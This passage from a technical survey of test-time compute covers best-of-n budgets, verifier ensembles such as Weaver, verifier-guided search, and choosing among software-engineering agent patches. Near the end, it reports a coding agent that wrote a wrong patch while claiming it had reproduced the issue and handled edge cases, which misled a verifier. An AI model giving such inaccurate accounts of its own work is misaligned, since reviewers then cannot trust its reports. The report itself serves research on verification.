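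Measuring the larger budgets directly takes many sampled answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied how many are needed to measure a whole best-of-n curve reliably. The n that looks best on a measured curve probably looks good partly by luck, so the margin of error has to hold for every n at once. For 100 questions, n up to 64 and a margin of about three points either way, a standard method needs 192,000 answers, while the method they developed needed 79,133.

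Some of that sampling is unavoidable, because a rare answer with a very high score, like those in the example's top group, can decide the result at large n. Their lower bound implies that measuring a curve up to n = 1,000 with the same margin takes at least about 18,500 answers across the benchmark, even if the generator's answers are otherwise completely consistent.

Drawing many samples may seldom be worthwhile. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers, and the median curve was already within about three points of its best value by n = 10.

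### Planning a budget from a labeled pilot

The success formula can also help decide how to use a fixed amount of computation. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts from a pilot, typically 8 to 64 solutions per problem, each labeled with whether it is correct and whether the verifier accepted it. From these it estimates how solve rates and verifier errors vary between problems, how often two generators fail on the same problems, and how often repeated verdicts on one solution agree. It then calculates the expected success of many plans and picks the best. A plan might specify which generators to use, how many solutions to draw, how many verdicts to get on each, and where to set the threshold.

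In tests on new problems, the best version of the planner for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, but that comparison is not very meaningful because some budgets were too small for even one solution from the 70B model. In those cases the rule submitted nothing, although switching to the 8B model was the obvious choice. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner beat the same rule by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

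The results on how much to verify are more useful. A language model scored patches for software issues. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected patch had no replacement, as in the first row of the coverage table. The planner used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

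Taking more verdicts on each solution also helps in only some cases. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, choosing the judge for each verdict at random from eight language models. With many samples, majority voting raises the ceiling for a problem only if it raises t/f. On MATH problems, t rose from 93.1% to 95.5% and f from 50.7% to 53.4%, so t/f fell slightly and success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, f fell by a quarter while t rose by 7%, and success with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points.

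The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one ranks first. On CodeContests, its worst forecast among the plans was off by about 6 points on average, but the plan it chose was 0.6 points below the best. Extending the pilot's curve predicted best-of-n accuracy on software patches better than the planner's method did, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3.

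Under the formula, a second accepted solution is also no more likely to be correct than the first, so once the verifier accepts one, the system can stop sampling for that problem and use the remaining attempts on problems that have no accepted solution yet. In a simulation based on CodeContests results, a version of the planner that did this and updated its choices after each rejection scored 0.56 points higher than a fixed plan with the same total budget.

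All of this assumes that the pilot resembles the system in use. Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest software-engineering systems to predict how many issues later ones would solve, and his predictions were much too low with every method he tried. A developer who replaces the generator therefore needs a new pilot.

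## Weaver, an ensemble of weak verifiers

If a verifier keeps making the same mistake, asking it again helps little, and a developer may do better to ask several different ones. Hundreds of reward models are free to download and almost any chat model can act as a judge, but knowing which to trust on a given kind of problem is harder. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers and uses very few labeled answers to estimate how much to trust each one.

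When each verifier selected solutions by itself, the best was about 29 points more accurate than the worst, but a plain average of their scores gives both the same weight. Weights learned from a large labeled set did up to 11.2 points better than a plain average. But weights fitted by logistic regression with only 1% of the problems labeled gave 70.5% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, below the 78% the generator scored with a single attempt.

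### From scores to votes

Weaver first rescales each verifier's scores to between 0 and 1, then turns them into votes to accept or reject. A score of 0.8 can be high for one verifier and ordinary for another, so Weaver sets the thresholds for these votes using a small labeled sample.

Next, Weaver drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. If between 20% and 80% of the solutions are correct, it removes any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it removes only verifiers that accept more than 80%, and if more than 80% are correct, it removes only verifiers that accept fewer than 20%. Dropping these verifiers made little difference on the MATH problems, but it raised accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 52.0% to 72.7%.

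These steps need some labels. The team labeled about 1% of the problems, or 5 to 10 per test set, but each labeled problem has 100 solutions. They had also used labels from the benchmarks' training sets to exclude reward models that ranked solutions no better than chance. In one test, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the problems, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. In another test, labels for 1% of the problems were enough to reach 87.5%.

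### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, vote on the same large set of solutions, and nobody has an answer key. A and B agree on 74% of the solutions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%.

Assume that each verifier is right equally often on correct and wrong solutions, and write a for that accuracy. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement of A and B = a_A × a_B + (1 − a_A)(1 − a_B).

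Now let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect verifier. The equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c_A × c_B.

The three agreement rates therefore give c_A × c_B = 0.48, c_A × c_C = 0.16 and c_B × c_C = 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_A² = 0.64, so c_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. B is then right 80% of the time and C 60%.

The same agreement rates also fit a second solution, in which all three values of c are negative and the verifiers are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Weaver therefore has to assume that most of its verifiers are better than chance, which is another reason to remove the poor ones first.

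Weaver doesn't assume that a verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions. It estimates a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f for each one. If p is the share of all solutions that are correct, which the team estimates from the labeled problems, then

share accepted by A = p × t_A + (1 − p) × f_A, and

share accepted by both A and B = p × t_A × t_B + (1 − p) × f_A × f_B.

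With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all the equations at once.

The rates determine the weights. A vote to accept multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by t/f, and a vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). In the example, A's vote changes the odds by a factor of 9, B's by 4 and C's by 1.5. If A accepts a solution that B and C reject, even odds become 9/(4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1, in favor of the solution, which a simple majority would have rejected.

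These estimates assume independence, meaning that once we know whether a solution is correct, one verifier's vote gives no further information about another's. When that is false, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 60% of the time and always vote alike, perhaps because both derive from the same model. A agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. Because the calculation treats their shared errors as evidence of accuracy, it now estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right 58% of the time.

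### Matching a reasoning model

The main test used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta that does not write long reasoning before it answers. The model generated 100 solutions to each problem in four test sets: 500 MATH problems, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), the college-level questions of MMLU, and MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.4% |
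| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Best-of-100 with a top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Best-of-100 with the plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 86.7% |
| Coverage at 100 samples | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, scored higher than Weaver on MATH and GPQA but lower on the two MMLU sets. It answered each question once, whereas Weaver needed 100 solutions and up to 3,300 scores per question. Three of the four test sets are multiple-choice, so a generator will often pick the right option by luck at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage therefore overstates how many of these problems it can solve.

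The reward models in the table were the top-ranked ones on a public leaderboard, which turned out to be a poor guide. When the team used the answer key to find the best reward model for the MATH problems, it reached 94.4%, slightly above Weaver's 93.4%. Weaver came close without needing the best verifier to be identified in advance. On GPQA, the best reward model alone reached only 58.4%, so combining verifiers helped much more. With the same verifiers, Weaver's weights did 2.4 to 10.1 points better than a plain average, depending on the test set.

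Different verifiers also helped more than repeated verdicts from one. The team picked the best judges using the answer key and compared three ways of using them:

| | MATH | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, one verdict | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Best judge, five verdicts with different prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Five best judges, one verdict each | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

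Weaver performs worse when correct solutions are rare. The team reports that Weaver performed poorly on AIMO 2024, a set of competition problems on which few solutions were correct.

Iyengar used Weaver's released scores to pick the highest-scoring solution to each problem. Accuracy was 86% to 93% on the MATH problems but only about 43% on GPQA, roughly what the generator scores with one attempt and far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. Iyengar tested 646 GPQA questions, not only the Diamond subset, so the two GPQA figures are not directly comparable. Still, the large gap is a reason to test Weaver on new questions before relying on it.

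### How weak the verifiers were

Weaver uses "weak" to mean imperfect, not necessarily weaker than the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the verifiers' sizes but not how many problems each could solve. About half of the listed models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of these are probably weaker than the 70B generator. Others are about the same size as the generator, and one of the judges is Llama 3.3 70B itself. Some, such as the reasoning model QwQ-32B, are probably stronger at math and science. The paper's summary describes the verifiers as 70B or smaller and its results give a maximum of 72B, but its list of tested models includes judges with up to 405 billion parameters.

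The 87.7% result therefore doesn't show that weak models alone can raise a strong one to that level. In a second test, the generator was Llama 3.1 8B and the verifiers had at most 8 billion parameters. Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting and 47.2% for a single attempt. Here too, some of the verifiers came from models trained specially for math, which may solve more of the MATH problems than the generator does.

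The small scorer that the team trained to imitate Weaver is a clearer case of a weak verifier. It has 400 million parameters, reads a problem together with a solution, and predicts the probability that Weaver would assign. It kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy (the paper also gives 98.2%) and beat majority voting on GPQA Diamond by 23 points. The team reports that it cuts verification compute by 99.97%. Their totals for one problem, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), give a reduction of only 97%, probably because the second total includes generating the solutions.

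This scorer is less than a hundredth of the generator's size, but it was trained on the judgments of much larger models. The team trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so both sets contained the same generator's solutions to the same kind of question. Like the trained verifiers of 2021 and 2024, it could be less accurate on solutions from a new generator.

### The same answers fool most judges

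Weaver works best if verifiers rarely agree on a wrong answer, and the figures for GPQA Diamond are encouraging. *Weaver*, a blog post about the system by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that the verifiers' joint verdict was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of the roughly 30 agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

The MATH data look worse. Using the verdicts released with Weaver, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the 11,015 wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, at most about 15% of those answers would have fooled six or more of them.

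The two findings can both be true because most of the MATH solutions are correct. If every correct solution also won at least six votes, 91% of the answers with six or more votes would be right. On a problem that the generator solves only 10% of the time, only 25% would be right at the same voting rates, so agreement among judges is least reliable on the hard problems where a developer needs it most.

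Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They found that each added verifier helped less than the one before, and attributed this to shared biases on hard examples. Converting scores to votes and dropping poor verifiers made the remaining ones less dependent on one another. Shared mistakes inflate Weaver's confidence, but it can still choose correct solutions, since best-of-n only requires them to rank above wrong ones.

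### When more votes lower precision

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote worse than a single verdict. Iyengar proves that voting lowers precision on a given problem, and with it the ceiling on repeated sampling, exactly when it reduces t/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct solutions to the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

He gives a constructed example with a solve rate of 40%. Of the correct solutions, 90% persuade every judge and 10% persuade none, so t is 0.9 however many judges vote. Of the wrong solutions, 60% are plausible and persuade a judge three times in four, while the other 40% persuade a judge one time in twenty. A single verdict accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of wrong solutions, and its precision is

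0.36 / (0.36 + 0.6 × 0.47) = 56%.

With enough votes, the majority accepts every plausible wrong solution and rejects the other wrong ones. The false positive rate rises to 60%, and precision falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36), or 50%. Single verdicts sometimes rejected plausible wrong solutions, but only by chance, and voting removes that randomness.

A rise in f does not by itself lower precision. Suppose instead that a judge accepts each correct solution 60% of the time. A majority vote of many judges then accepts every correct solution, so t rises from 0.6 to 1. Precision rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote also accepts more wrong solutions.

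On real data the damage was small. The tests used simple majorities of randomly chosen judges, without Weaver's weights. Nine verdicts gave a lower ceiling than one on 61% of the MATH problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed (71.8% and 71.7%). On GPQA, nine verdicts raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions, and the average rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. A verifier that averages over several rationales, as Google DeepMind's did in 2024, runs a similar risk because all the votes come from one model.

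### Sending only doubtful cases to a stronger verifier

When weak verifiers are inconclusive, a system can consult a strong but expensive one, such as a person or a real-world test, instead of collecting more weak verdicts. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show that the best policy has two thresholds if the weak verifier's scores are calibrated. The system accepts solutions that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

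The thresholds depend on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose that accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as paying for 10 strong checks, and rejecting a correct one as much as paying for 5. Measured in strong checks, the expected loss for a solution with a score of w is 10(1 − w) for accepting it, 5w for rejecting it, and 1 for checking it. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, and rejecting does when w is below 0.2. A weak verifier saves strong checks only if many of its scores fall outside the range from 0.2 to 0.9. A verifier that gives every solution the average solve rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

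Real scores are often badly calibrated, so the team also designed a method that adjusts the thresholds using the strong verifier's verdicts as they arrive. The user sets a limit on the share of wrong solutions that the system may accept unchecked, and another on the share of correct ones it may reject unchecked. The system also sends the strong verifier a small random sample of the confident cases, since the wrong solutions it accepts would otherwise go undetected. The team proves that both error rates stay near their limits over a long run, whatever the quality of the weak verifier.

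They tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, with a check after each digit that the model proposed:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both error limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both error limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With limits of 1%, the system got most of the benefit of full checking with 46% fewer strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where full checking gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem and the selective method gave 60% with 2. The weak scores were less decisive on these problems, so accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra checks.

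These experiments treat the strong verifier as always right, but a larger language model in that role would make mistakes. The method also has trouble with wrong answers that most of the weak verifiers score highly, because it tends to accept them unchecked. The random checks eventually catch these answers, and the upper threshold then rises until the error rate is back near its limit. The system stays reliable on average, but it has to send more solutions, including many correct ones, to the strong verifier.

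## Step-by-step search guided by a verifier

In best-of-n, the generator finishes every solution before the verifier scores any of them. If the second line of a 30-line solution contains a fatal error, the generator still writes the remaining 28. A verifier-guided search scores partial solutions, so it can drop the bad ones early and use its computation on the rest.

The usual algorithm is step-level beam search, where a step is typically one line of the solution. Suppose the search considers eight candidates at a time and keeps two:

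1. The generator writes eight versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The generator continues each of these in four different ways, which gives eight candidates again.
4. The system goes on scoring and extending until both solutions are finished, and submits the one with the higher score.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

The verifier can be a process verifier, trained on labels for individual steps, or a value model, which estimates how likely the generator is to reach a correct final answer. Their scores can differ. A solution to the counting problem from the first section might begin "50 numbers are even and 33 are multiples of 3, which makes 83". These statements are true, so a process verifier should score them highly. A value model should give them a low score if the generator usually goes on to make the mistake of subtracting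 the overlap only once.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a value model from final answers alone. As OpenAI had done in 2021, they labelled every part of a solution by whether its final answer was correct, so the model learned to estimate how likely a partial solution was to reach a correct answer.

One test of the value model used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A first move can be correct arithmetic and still make 24 impossible to reach. The 7B generator solved 11% of the puzzles by itself and 11.7% with majority voting over 100 attempts. Search guided by the value model, with 20 candidates per step, solved 78.7%.

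Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared a value model with a process verifier as guides for beam search, using a 1.5B generator and 7B verifiers on five benchmarks. Beam search averaged 58.7% with the value model but only 46.0% with the process verifier, below the 47.9% of a single unguided attempt. The search with the process verifier also generated about 60% more text. This fits the team's observation that step scores can favor safe steps, such as restating the problem, that make no progress. Both verifiers were trained on math problems, and on MATH the difference was much smaller (80.1% against 77.4%).

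### An early lead that disappears

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the coverage of search with that of plain repeated sampling. They fine-tuned two open 7B models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH, and trained the verifiers from the same models, so the generators and verifiers were the same size. During search, they kept up to 32 partial solutions and considered eight candidates for each.

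On GSM8K, search guided by a process verifier beat repeated sampling by over 20 points with one finished solution per problem. It was already behind at 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The comparison gave search an advantage, because search generates eight candidates for every step it keeps and so produces about eight times as much text per finished solution. However, a search that loses coverage may also leave fewer wrong solutions to choose from, and the team did not measure the accuracy of submitted answers.

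MATH has five difficulty levels. The table gives DeepSeekMath's coverage with search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in points. "Unseen" means that the team left that level out of the training data.

| Level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
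| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search guided by the value model falls steadily further behind as problems get harder, and further still on unseen levels, even though search should help most on hard problems, where complete correct solutions are rare. Part of this trend may come from the easy problems, which leave little room for a gap if both methods solve nearly all of them in 32 attempts. The process verifier does worse almost everywhere, perhaps because its training labels were noisy.

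### Why the search fails

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined failed value-guided searches. They had the generator finish each partial solution several times, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had found viable partial solutions but discarded all of them at some step. In the rest, the generator had not produced any viable ones. Bad selections were most common where few candidates were viable. The viability test is lenient, since a partial solution that succeeds only once in 16 attempts passes, even though a verifier could reasonably rank it low.

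With more candidate first steps, up to 256, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the verifier's selections improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer an explanation. Suppose one right candidate deserves a score Δ higher than the wrong ones, and the verifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. With n candidates, the luckiest wrong one gets a bonus of about

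σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).

Once this exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate tends to outscore the right one. This happens with more than roughly 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²) candidates, which is about 8 when Δ = 2σ and about 91 when Δ = 3σ. A more accurate verifier therefore allows a much wider search. The limit is conservative, because a search usually keeps several candidates and more than one may be right.

One experiment tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. With four paths and 16 candidates per step, a process verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single attempt. When the generator's own confidence served as the score, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. The experiment used no more than four paths, so it does not show whether searching more paths with the process verifier would eventually lower accuracy too.

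### How pruning errors accumulate

Beam search cannot recover a discarded path. If each of eight steps keeps a viable path with probability 0.95, all eight do so with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. Over 30 steps, the maximum in the MATH experiments, the probability falls to 21%. Best-of-n selects only once, at the end, so the verifier has only one chance to discard a viable solution, though false positives can still lead to a wrong choice, as they do with code.

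Search can still be the better choice if the generator rarely gets through every step unaided. Compare best-of-8 with a search that keeps one path and writes eight candidates per step, which takes the same amount of text. The problem has eight steps, and whenever there is a right candidate, the verifier picks one 95% of the time:

| Chance that the generator gets a step right | Best-of-8 | Search |
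|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 64% |
| 90% | 94% | 66% |

In the first row, only one complete solution in 256 is right, so best-of-8 seldom has a right one to pick. In the second row, best-of-8 almost always has a right solution to pick, and search loses accuracy because it has to choose eight times. The 95% assumption is generous for the first row, because verifiers select least accurately when few candidates are right.

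Early steps are also harder to judge. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that a process verifier's scores near the end of a solution had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37. The study used a 7B generator and a 7B verifier on 23 sets of math problems, and none of its searches beat best-of-8, which averaged 72.7% accuracy. Beam search reached 71.9% and generated considerably more text.

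*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the advantage on long solutions mathematically. The known guarantees for best-of-n can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the solution's length. The paper's modified beam search avoids this by ignoring continuations that the generator rarely writes. However, it ranks partial solutions by the generator's own probabilities, without a learned verifier. The proof also assumes that the generator always gives the right path a higher probability than any alternative, which is doubtful on hard problems.

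### Pruning less and choosing at random

A simple remedy is to keep more partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang found that this narrowed the gap between the verifier's selections and perfect ones, but the gap was still significant with 16 paths.

They also tried choosing partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores. At one setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0. Even so, the share of selections that kept a viable path was 6.1 points higher on MATH, and 11.2 points higher on both unseen levels, than when they strictly followed the value model's scores. They tested single selections, not whole searches, and a search that ignored the scores completely would have no advantage over repeated sampling.

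Another remedy was to complete each partial solution once and have the verifier score the result. This improved results by 1.7 to 6.0 points, and it worked best when the system ignored the partial solution's own score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes lookahead search, a similar method that uses less computation because it generates only a few more steps before scoring.

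*Rollout Roulette* (2025) uses particle filtering, which randomly selects which partial solutions to keep, with probabilities proportional to weights based on their scores. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that this method can still settle on a few paths too early if the verifier is overconfident, and adds measures to preserve variety.

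Fadeeva and colleagues combine randomness with majority voting. Their system accepts a proposed step with probability (V × Q)^α, where V is the process verifier's score, Q is the value model's score, and α sets how strictly the system follows these scores. With V = 0.95 and α = 10, a step with Q = 0.9 has a 21% chance of acceptance, and one with Q = 0.8 has a 6% chance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and chooses the most common answer.

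| Method | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Computation per MATH problem (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority voting, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 45 |
| Voting weighted by verifier scores, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search with a value model, then voting | 60.7% | 217 |
| Random acceptance, then voting (α = 10) | 63.1% | 290 |

Random acceptance had the highest accuracy but took over six times as much computation as plain voting, largely because the verifiers are much bigger than the generator. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, beam search got worse as its budget increased, while random acceptance stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget. Those tests used only 100 problems from each benchmark.

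### Going back

A search that can erase steps can recover from a wrong selection. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested this at points where a language model had been about to make a mistake. Continuing from those points gave a correct result 33% of the time. Erasing the last two tokens before continuing raised this to 44%, and erasing eight raised it to 79%.

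The system has to rely on an imperfect verifier to decide when to backtrack. VGB, the algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), makes a weighted random choice between adding a step and erasing the last one. The weight on erasing is the estimated value of the current partial solution. The weight on each possible next step is the generator's probability of writing it, multiplied by the estimated value after it. If the current estimate is 0.4 but the estimates after the next step average only 0.1, the drop indicates that the current estimate was too high, and VGB erases the last step with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

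Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can sample correct solutions in the right proportions at any length, even if every value estimate is off by a constant factor. Without VGB's backtracking, such errors can build up from step to step. The guarantee requires an exact check of finished solutions, which a proof checker can provide but a learned verifier cannot. The paper proves only a weaker result for a learned final check.

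VGB is also slow. A partial solution's true value equals the average value of its continuations, so with perfect estimates VGB backtracks as often as it moves forward. Even in an improved version, the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. The experiments were small and included no math reasoning. When a 0.5B model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the desired mix of lengths better than the same method without backtracking, but the two did not clearly differ on the other two measures.

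### Search with reasoning models

Reasoning models already do some of this search themselves, trying an approach and returning to an earlier point within one long text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, lists process verifiers and tree search among the developers' unsuccessful attempts. They found the space of possible continuations far larger than in chess, and had trouble improving the model through repeated rounds of search. But the paper acknowledges that search with an already trained value model can improve answers.

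Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had some success with smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Because long reasoning is hard to divide into steps, they scored blocks of 4,096 tokens. A 16,000-token solution then goes through about four selections, and at 95% each, a viable path survives 81% of the time. Their value model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the accuracies are averages over four math competitions:

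| Generator | Solutions per problem | Majority voting | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

A small value model therefore helped generators several times its size, though it helped the largest one least. On AIME 2025 alone, search with the 14B generator did worse than majority voting (59.6% against 67.0%), possibly because the value model learned from solutions completed by the 1.5B generator. It estimates whether the 1.5B model would succeed from a given point, and the 14B model might succeed where the smaller one fails. With the 1.5B generator, weighting the votes by value without search gave 43.2%, so search added only 2.5 points.

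Researchers still use this kind of search in 2026, mostly with small generators. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses beam search with a 1.7B Qwen3 generator to compare ways of training process verifiers. The best verifier beat an outcome-trained value model by 4.9 points on MATH problems at the widest setting. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3B model with beam search is about as accurate as a 32B model on three math datasets. *DeepSearch* (2025) instead uses tree search while training a reasoning model. These papers don't show whether the leading commercial models search this way when they answer, and their developers publish little about it.

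## Choosing among patches written by software-engineering agents

A software-engineering agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a code repository. It receives an issue, usually a bug report, then searches and edits the files, runs commands and reads the output, often over dozens of turns. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Developers can run the agent many times on the same issue, but they submit only one patch. Majority voting is harder to apply here than in math because two correct patches may contain different code.

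Most of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes two groups of tests that the agent does not see. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other checks that the patch has not broken anything else.

### Running tests or reading the record

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a 32B agent on successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and builds two verifiers for it. One verifier runs tests, and the other only reads text.

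The test-based verifier uses a second 32B agent, trained to write tests. The agent looks at the repository's existing tests and writes ten new ones meant to reproduce the bug and cover unusual inputs. A patch scores one point for each new test it passes, but it scores zero if another candidate does better on the existing tests.

The other verifier is a 14B model that reads the issue, the final patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's thoughts, its commands and their output. It outputs YES or NO, and the probability of YES is its score, as in GenRM. It runs no code itself, but the record may include results of tests the agent ran.

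| Method, with 26 attempts per issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Reader alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reader and the repository's old tests | 47.4% |
| Reader, old tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone closes about 30% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection. Together they close 55%.

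The system keeps only the patches that the reader scores highest, then adds each patch's number of passed tests to its reader score. The number of passed tests is a whole number and the reader's score is at most 1, so in the sum the reader's score only breaks ties. Suppose patch A passes nine tests and gets 0.05 from the reader, while B and C pass eight and get 0.9 and 0.6. A has the highest sum, 9.05, but if the shortlist leaves A out, B wins with 8.9. The shortlist raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, a gain of six issues.

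Writing more tests can also be a better use of computation than writing more patches. Increasing the number of patches per issue from 16 to 21 raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Adding five runs of the testing agent instead, which usually take much less computation, raised it to 49.3%.

### How each verifier fails

The main weakness of the generated tests is that they leave many patches tied. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. Many tests passed even on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the official fix, mostly because the tests had errors. Harmful tests, which passed a wrong patch and failed the correct ones, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues.

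A verifier that reads the agent's own account of its work can be misled by it. In one attempt at an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent wrote an incorrect patch but claimed that it had "Successfully reproduced the issue" and "Ensured edge cases are handled". The verifier accepted the patch. Jain and colleagues measured which passages received the most attention inside the model as it judged the patch, and the top two were confident summaries like these.

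They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, but their other experiment gives only modest support for this. A verifier trained on the patch alone reached 37.6%, one trained on the full record without the agent's thoughts reached 41.4%, and one trained on everything reached 42.8%. The thoughts added 1.4 points, or seven issues, while the rest of the record added 3.8. The rest includes command output, which can show a failed test, and that is a good reason to reject a patch.

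### Training a reader on 100,000 attempts

Jain and colleagues trained their verifier on 5,700 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 32B agent, half of them successful. Tests determined which attempts succeeded, so it is an outcome verifier. It has less than half as many parameters as the agent but, like the math verifiers of 2021 and 2024, it was trained on attempts by the generator it would later judge.

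Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *SWE-RM*. They collected over 400,000 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 and two of Alibaba's coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. About 100,000 of the attempts were usable. Their verifier has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It too reads the record and answers YES or NO.

Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max. SWE-RM is almost certainly weaker than Max at fixing issues, because the same base model resolved at most 54.8% when the team trained it as an agent.

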